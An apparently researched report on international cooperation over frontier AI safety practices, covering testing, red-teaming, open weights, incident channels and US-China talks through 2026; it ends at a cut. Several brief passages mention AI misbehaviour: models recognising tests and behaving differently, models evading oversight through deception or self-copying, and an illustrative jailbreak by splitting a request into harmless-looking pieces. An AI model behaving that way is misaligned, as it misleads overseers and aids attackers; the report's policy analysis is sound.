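# International Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety Practices: Shared Interests and Forms of Cooperation

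## What sharing safety practices between governments means

In international dialogue on frontier AI safety practices, governments share practical knowledge about how to test the most capable AI models, how to prevent their misuse, and whom to warn when one causes harm. Governments took up the subject at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The participants now include states that are rivals in most other matters, above all the United States and China.

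A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program and answer questions across many fields) at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is, even though its capabilities have not changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses the phrase "particularly capable general-purpose AI" and does not define the term more precisely.

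A safety practice is a repeatable procedure for finding, reducing or responding to a model's risks. Because it is repeatable, a team in another country can carry it out on a different model. People abroad may therefore get much more use from the test a company ran than from the company's confidence that its model is safe.

### One model, from first test to first incident

Take a model called Heron. Heron and its numbers are invented, but the procedures are common ones.

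Before release, Heron's maker runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well safeguards restrain it. One evaluation has 50 hacking exercises on computers cut off from the internet. Heron solves 9 when given a plain instruction. Without changing the model, the testers then give it a command line, prompt it to break each exercise into steps, run it ten times and keep the best attempt. Heron now solves 22.

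Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the ones above and more elaborate ones, such as having several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Another government can therefore learn very little from a score alone. Heron's scores of 9 and 22 are both accurate, but only 22 is a fair guide to what a skilled criminal could get out of it. Even 22 may be too low, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

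The company had written down in advance that a score above 15 would trigger extra safeguards, which is an if-then commitment. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such commitments are the core of these frameworks.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Heron refuses to write a break-in tool, but when a red-teamer asks for it in eleven harmless-looking pieces, Heron writes all eleven. A fixed set of exercises would have missed this, whereas a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. This flexibility also makes results hard to reproduce. Two teams with different instructions, or a different number of days, may find different weaknesses, and a team that finds none has not shown that the model is free of them.

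The company trains Heron to refuse the pieces too, filters requests and answers, and has staff watch for suspicious accounts. Engineers call this defence-in-depth. Each layer misses some misuse, but they hope another layer will catch it. The company then releases Heron in stages. For the first two months, only 40 operators of hospitals and power grids can use it, so that they can find and fix their own weak points first. After that, anyone can open an account. The company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own machines.

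Five weeks later, the monitoring staff notice three accounts using Heron to probe hospital computers in another country. The company follows its incident plan by closing the accounts, saving the logs, tightening the filter and informing its own government. But the plan includes no steps for warning the other country. Nobody at the company knows whom to call there, and an official who answered would have no quick way to tell a real warning from a hoax.

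### How a risk crosses borders

Heron never left its maker's data centre, but the harm still reached other countries because anyone with an account could use the model over the internet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) puts such risks first among the reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology, because no state can manage them alone. One precedent it gives is a set of agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

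The point is even clearer with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the company had published Heron's weights, its incident plan would have failed at the first step because there would have been no account to close or log to read. The filters would have stayed on the company's servers. The trained-in refusals would have remained in the weights, but a user with some skill can train them away. Hosting sites can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual abusers, but copies survive elsewhere and nobody can recall them. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the owner of a closed model can.

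Open weights also let researchers without a large budget study a model and find its faults, let speakers of small languages adapt it, and let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

Sharing safety practices is urgent for governments because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. The AI Security Institute, using outside data, estimated the gap at four to eight months. If that holds, a hacking skill that one company keeps behind filters will be available in a downloadable model within a year, quite possibly from a developer in another country. Benchmarks are only a rough guide to any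 single skill, so the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter. Either way, the first company's safeguards delay the spread of the skill, and hospitals benefit from that delay only if someone tells them what is coming.

Developers can add some safeguards to open-weight models only before publication. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. Each developer can protect only its own models this way, so the practice is most useful when developers in several countries adopt it.

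### Forms of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or separately pursue an agreed aim, and collaboration, in which they work on the aim jointly. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions for AI. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They admit that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction affects what governments must share. If two governments test a model like Heron for hacking skill together, they have to share access to the model, the exercises and the people who wrote them. They need not share any of this if each only promises to run its own tests.

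The form of an arrangement is separate from how closely the parties work together. In a best-practice exchange, governments tell each other how they test or safeguard models, without making any commitments. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the think tank IAPS, lists lessons from risk assessment before release, capability evaluations, outside audits and red-teaming as suitable material. In Heron's case, one side might explain why it runs each exercise ten times without sharing the exercises themselves.

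A standard is a written specification detailed enough that an outsider can check whether someone has followed it. It stays voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a borderline case because companies sign it by choice, but signing helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

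A treaty binds states and can set detailed rules between militaries that distrust each other. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type, and the country being observed may inspect the aircraft before take-off. States can still leave such a treaty, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

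An incident channel is an agreed line, with named contacts, for warning another government of a serious AI incident. It need not carry any technical know-how. If the two countries in Heron's case had had one, the message could have been a few lines long, giving the hospitals, the start time and the source addresses. The two sides do have to agree beforehand on which events count. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, a range wide enough that two governments could disagree about much of it. The United States and China are working at the same time on an alert channel and an exchange of best practices on testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

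Exchanges on safety practices also differ in who takes part. Track I talks are official and take place between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and bring together experts or former officials, who can compare practices frankly but cannot commit a state to anything. In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. That same month, specialists from both countries met in Thailand as part of a longer-running Track II exchange, according to *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (DefenseScoop, 2024).

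Track 1.5 lies between the two, though organizations define it differently. Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute, uses the term for dialogues that officials attend in a private capacity. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) uses it for exchanges among selected current and former policymakers, military officers and experts. A China-US dialogue under that label met in Beijing in August 2026, with Chinese government agencies attending and AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

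Unofficial talks sometimes turn into official ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as an example. More often, their results are modest. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings paper by participants in a Track II series run with Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the series' glossary of military AI terms. The participants set out to explain and compare how each side understood words such as "autonomy", not to agree on shared definitions. For officials about to negotiate, that comparison may be more useful than a vague common definition.

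### "Super intelligence" in American texts

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

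Until a new definition takes effect, SI (super intelligence) means whatever American law already defines as AI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition includes spam filters, for example. In the AI industry, the single word "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A reader who confuses the two could think an American text on "SI incidents" concerns only superhuman machines, when it also covers ordinary AI.

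Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has directed state agencies to keep "AI". NIST's November bulletin uses "SI" for the subject of a May workshop, held months before the order. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows most clearly how the terms correspond, because it quotes both governments' texts on the same agreement. The White House text refers to an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", which the text from China's State Council calls an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

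### Who holds the knowledge

Governments do not have most of the information they might want to share, because companies train the models, hold the weights and see the usage logs. The companies share some of this information with one another, partly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and publish some in the reports that accompany new models. In China, the AI Industry Alliance coordinated safety pledges by 17 companies in December 2024. The EU has a more formal route, in which companies that sign its Code of Practice commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

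Governments set up institutes to narrow that gap. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested models before their release and began joint testing with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two. Such institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Even within this fairly friendly group, members have not settled what evaluators should share with each other and what they should withhold, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

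Security agencies hold a third body of knowledge, and it is the hardest to share. Under the American executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued in June 2026, several departments develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws together with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing. It lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers but has no provision for sharing them with other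 governments.

An American delegation could therefore describe in general terms how it tests a model like Heron, but might be unable to reveal the exercises, the threshold or the score. Other governments with strong intelligence services are probably in a similar position. This is why it helps to ask separately which safety topics enough governments care about to discuss at all, and which forms of cooperation have worked, whether for AI so far or for older technologies that states also had reason to guard. Hacking could easily be the topic that interests the most governments and also the one on which they can tell each other least, in which case the form of cooperation would matter a good deal.

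## What governments have said and agreed, 2023 to December 2026

Since late 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI safety at four large summits, at the United Nations and in a series of meetings between the United States and China, but they have signed very little. Much of what newspapers say the two countries have agreed comes from speeches and interviews by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and China's official texts match only part of it.

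### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to China Daily. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation. Their concerns covered both deliberate misuse and loss of human control over models. The declaration imposes no obligations, but its signatories said they would identify shared risks and build their own policies around them.

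The summit's most solid result was the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, nominated or supported by over 30 countries and international organizations, including China. Stephen Clare, its lead writer, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI and little consensus on "the actual technical realities".

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific about severe risks. Among these they included models that could help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through manipulation, deception or copying themselves. China took part in the ministers' session but did not endorse their statement. In the Seoul text most relevant to safety practices, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, promised to publish frameworks setting out the level of risk at which they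 would hold a model back.

In Paris in February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. The Bletchley declaration is therefore the only text from those three summits that both the United States and China signed. The Paris statement dealt largely with access to AI, its energy use and its effect on jobs, so a government could reject it and still care a good deal about model testing.

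New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* has notes on one session there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI's harms cross borders and need coordinated governance. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said that inclusive, evidence-based dialogue builds trust. Another speaker called risk management fragmented and non-binding, and wanted middle powers to do more about it. The organizers hoped to reconvene around the UN General Assembly. The session is evidence of interest in coordination beyond the two largest AI powers, but its speakers could not commit any government.

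### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance under Resolution 79/325. The panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year. According to a UN transcript, the official who opened one briefing told delegates that no country or company should write the rules alone.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations, and was chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. IT-Online reports that Estonia's Rein Tammsaar hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", an allusion to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. The programme was more modest and offered the loosest form of best-practice exchange, with almost every state present. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, heads of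 delegation could describe their national experience, best practices and lessons learned, and a closing plenary would then draw the discussions together.

Costa Rica made one of the more concrete proposals. According to another United Nations transcript, it wanted governments to agree on shared terminology and comparable risk classifications before the 2027 session. This would help a country without its own testing institute understand a foreign risk rating without repeating the assessment.

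Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reviewed that summer's meetings, including China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and concluded that the UN forum was advancing while the two largest AI powers were moving further apart.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ended without a joint statement, a joint project or any new rules. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. China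 also wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

The choice of delegates suggests the two governments expected different kinds of talks. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated AI as a security problem. The Chinese team came mainly from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with support from the science, industry, planning and cyberspace agencies. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks.

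A second round never took place. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's China centre, argues that the channel did not survive the change of American president because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it without the institutions that understand frontier models. This is only partly convincing, since the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology led the American side. Geopolitechs gives a simpler explanation, that Trump's government was lukewarm about the dialogue and the real bargaining was about chips and computing power. Neither explains why there was no second round in the eight months President Biden still had in office after Geneva.

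At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another newsletter article, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this statement. The timing is consistent with that, although neither side had reported progress on the point in Geneva. The leaders signed no treaty, so neither country gained a way to check the other's compliance. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts still counted the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

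### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He had just described the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. By "protocol" he seems to have meant an understanding about how to proceed, rather than a signed text, which is what the word often means in diplomacy. He also said that America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk at all, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

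Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but said in the same answer that it was hard to propose them to a competitor.

China made its announcement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had discussed AI constructively and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. He gave no agenda and did not mention non-state actors. The White House had published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier, but had not formally announced a dialogue on AI by the time Guo spoke. At that point, the only indication of what the talks would cover came from an American television interview.

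Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors may also have been harder for China to accept than it sounded, because a strict reading would rule out publishing the models' weights. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. AI Safety China, which reports the remark, stresses that such experts do not speak for the government.

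Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable. In late June, by which time the talks might have started, he told an audience that the "biggest risk" in AI for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### New York and Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026. A few days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, had reported that Washington was willing to talk about dangers common to both countries. AI was one item in a trade negotiation, during which the two sides had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent described the meeting more warmly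 in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

Only the American side disclosed a proposal. Bessent said the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other. He proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and said AI must stay under human control. The ministry did not present these positions as agreed by both countries.

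Two short official passages describe what the two sides did agree on. The American one is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. The Chinese one is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published the next day.

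| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
| The technology's name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, and no point about a name |

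The two passages match closely enough to show that negotiators worked from common wording. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently counted the September talks as the first. The dates differ slightly, so an October meeting would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one.

Neither passage defines an incident, names a lead agency or sets a date for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other through the channel. In New York the Americans had proposed limiting it to incidents affecting national security, but the agreed wording does not include that limit. The Chinese list separately mentions that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

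China and the United States then described the result differently. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to limit it, writing in a post that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

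### The planned exchange on testing

In November, EconoTimes and other news outlets began to report that the two countries would also share methods for testing models. The reports are based on a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations. In his prepared remarks, which the Treasury released the same day, he said "We also expect to exchange best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected a similar exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

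"Expect" is weaker than his wording on the incident channel, which he said the two sides had agreed to establish. The September texts commit the governments to exchanging views on risks and benefits, which would cover testing, but neither text mentions it. Chinese coverage of the speech doesn't mention the plan either, so Bessent's statement is the only source for it. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but left out both the testing exchange and the channel. It was a short article about a gala dinner, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing objects.

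The speech also gave some indication of the channel's scope. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each nation would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. A government could therefore stay silent about an attack carried out with someone else's model, even if it noticed the attack first. It is hard to tell from one sentence whether Bessent intended this limit.

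### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They disagreed publicly about rules, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi's call for cooperation fits the position his diplomats took in Geneva in 2024, and Trump's warning fits the one Kratsios gave in September. Governments that disagree about global rules can still warn each other of incidents, and the American side has been careful to keep the two matters separate.

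Trump said in Shenzhen that the two leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Bessent gave details about military AI the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and he later spoke of launching a "major military operation". A rule covering "any" decision would require a person to take part whenever a drone picked a target, while one limited to "major" actions might cover little more than the decision to start a campaign. Either would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only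 nuclear weapons. But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Until a text exists, this is one participant's recollection of a conversation, though it is compatible with what Xi says about human control in general.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But in AsiaOne's account of his interview, Bessent names no separate working session of officials, no delegation and no agenda. He was talking mostly about weapons, chips and trade, so he could easily have left out a meeting of lower-ranking officials. His speech of 10 November, which discussed testing practices, human judgment and an incident channel,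 is the best guide to what a November round would have covered. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips and copied models

The dispute over chips has continued alongside the talks since Geneva. The United States limits Chinese companies' purchases of AI chips to slow the development of Chinese models. From Beijing's point of view, this makes US proposals to cooperate on the safety of those models hard to accept.

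The Commerce Department tightened the limits again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that the most advanced chip China could license was Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier product, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them because they were trying to build their own. He insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But China raised chips at the 2024 safety talks, which suggests that it does not fully separate the two subjects. Disputes over chips have strained the talks, but the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting both went ahead with the controls in place.

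American officials, for their part, complain that Chinese companies copy American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Asia Society's analysts list distillation alongside Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and the theft of trade secrets, and expect these grievances to make cyber risk an especially delicate subject for the dialogue. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen support this expectation. He called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

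American policy on access has also been unsettled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly used export-control law to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that hostile states or non-state actors would get around the model's safeguards. Officials who worry about foreigners using a model are likely to be wary of explaining to a rival how they test it.

### Who would run the talks

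Asia Society's analysts think that bureaucracy may limit the dialogue sooner than mistrust does. They describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where power lies mostly with people who cannot test frontier models.

Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump had given him. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and his staff is small. Most of the government's testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI evaluates models from the leading American companies under voluntary agreements and cannot hold up a release. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop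 publishing its evaluations for now.

Several other agencies have a claim to this role. The Office of the National Cyber Director wants to lead on frontier models, but it specialises in network defence. The NSA has the technical expertise, but an intelligence service would be an awkward choice for talks with China. The State Department has an arms-control bureau, but its methods may not suit a commercial technology. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and the analysts consider it the only part of the government that has regularly run classified evaluations.

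China's situation is similar. Its ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security all have an interest, as do the planning commission, the internet regulator and the armed forces. There is also a newer network of technical bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association. None of them has clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model, so an American tester would not know which one to contact as a counterpart.

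The analysts argue that an endorsement by two presidents, without agencies behind it, produces "a channel rather than a process". They do not claim that better organization would remove the rivalry. Their main evidence is Geneva, a single case whose outcome may have had other causes. The Lima statement is evidence against their argument, since two leaders agreed on it without such agencies, though a statement of principle needs no staff. An exchange on testing would need people on both sides who can interpret each other's results, and an incident channel would need someone who can both answer it and order action. The September texts assign neither job. The analysts expect the whole effort to take at least one to two years.

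### Which topics governments have named

The table separates topics in the US-China record by who raised them.

| Topic | Who named it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI in general | Both governments | Agreed text, September 2026 |
| AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed text, with "incident" undefined |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both governments | Affirmed by the leaders, November 2024 |
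| Humans in military decisions | Bessent; Xi speaks of human control generally | One side's account |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent; Xi speaks of preventing misuse | American aim, partly echoed |
| Testing before release | Bessent | American expectation |
| Joint exercises, common terminology, red-teaming methods, deepfake detection | Chinese experts | Proposals |

Both governments named biotechnology at Bletchley, and Asia Society notes that official documents in both countries mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But only commentators have proposed biological misuse as a subject for the two governments to discuss with each other.

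Cyber risk is in a similar position, except that officials do raise it, mostly as an accusation. Bessent's concern about non-state actors and the American proposal on national-security incidents would both cover hacking, so the subject may already be on the agenda under other names.

Of the three, harmful manipulation is the least well covered by government statements and agreements. At Bletchley both governments mentioned disinformation, and at Seoul ministers, without China, expressed concern about models that deceive the people overseeing them. Between the United States and China, the closest item is a suggestion by scholars in Beijing and Shanghai that the two countries work together on deepfakes.

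## Which safety topics appear in different countries' documents

Governments write short diplomatic texts for one another. Laws, standards and company reports written for domestic readers are longer and probably a better guide to which AI risks worry the people who write them. For that reason, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares such documents from the United States and China and leaves out international declarations. It uses documents collected in April 2024, and both countries have since replaced some of the most important ones.

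### How Siddiqui and colleagues compared the documents

The team read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. They found the government texts through a database of digital regulation and a report on Chinese AI safety by Concordia AI, a social enterprise. They also included white papers and model reports from AI companies. Most of the documents date from 2023 or later, although the team went back to 2021 where Chinese material was scarce. They excluded the rules of cities and American states. They preferred official texts but included two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

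They then went through each document line by line and labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. They took the labels from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University, and added a few. This produced 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese and 189 American.

Finally, two authors separately graded how far the two countries' quotations agreed in each category. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding of the topic, moderate if the two sides partly agreed but also differed in important ways, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. The grades therefore measure how similarly the two sides describe a topic, and provide little evidence of how much either side cares about it.

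| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking |
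| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two risks with strong overlap, reliability and transparency, concern ordinary product quality and have little to do with the dangers that brought the US and Chinese governments to Bletchley. NIST and China's industry ministry both use "reliability" to mean a system's ability to do what it should without failing. On transparency, the paper matches NIST's guidance with a Chinese AI standard and with China's 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms, which require services to tell users how they choose content. Agreement of this kind would help companies that sell in both markets, and the paper suggests pursuing it in standards bodies such as ISO.

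American and Chinese documents overlap only moderately on testing. Both call for evaluations before release, monitoring afterwards and standard methods for each, but the American texts concentrate on weapons and hacking, while the Chinese ones concentrate on what a model is allowed to output. The American texts call for red-teaming, which the study calls adversarial testing, mainly for powerful general-purpose models. A Chinese standard applies it to machine learning in general, and covers attackers who see only a model's answers as well as attackers who control its inner workings.

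The documents also differ on who should test the models. American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models, largely because independence was thought valuable in itself. An Alibaba white paper presents a neutral third party as an option for companies that cannot do the evaluation alone. Both countries have also had registration or reporting requirements, but the American duty to report depended on the computing power used in training (10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences), whereas Chinese companies must file algorithms that could sway public opinion.

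### Weapons, hacking and persuasion

"Dangerous capabilities" includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication, so its moderate grade is an average of very different results.

Siddiqui and colleagues found the overlap on CBRN "quite strong". However, the Chinese evidence was inconsistent. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its generative AI standard but removed the reference from a later draft. CAICT, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items it tested models on, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

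That choice of heading affects what a test measures. The Chinese test for illegal content checks whether a model gives a forbidden answer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet, weighed against the model's uses in defence. A model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook could fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, while a model that troubleshoots a user's failed experiment without mentioning any forbidden substance might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

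Biden's order covered models that could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and the TC260 standard mentioned malware. But a separate American order restricted investment in "countries of concern", mainly China, partly to keep American money from improving those countries' cyber capabilities.

Documents from both sides also addressed the theft of model weights. Biden's order and the companies' promises to the White House covered the protection of weights. Chinese companies noted the possibility of theft as early as 2021, and Tencent later described measures against leaks by its staff.

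Of the three topics, persuasion had the least overlap. The paper found limited recognition of it in China and much wider concern in the United States, although the American concern appeared in company documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and not in Biden's order. The paper notes that Chinese regulators have long supervised algorithms able to mobilize the public, and infers that mass persuasion by AI "is or could become" a worry for the state. This is plausible, though a government that fears unauthorized mobilization does not necessarily object to manipulation itself.

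### How far to trust the grades

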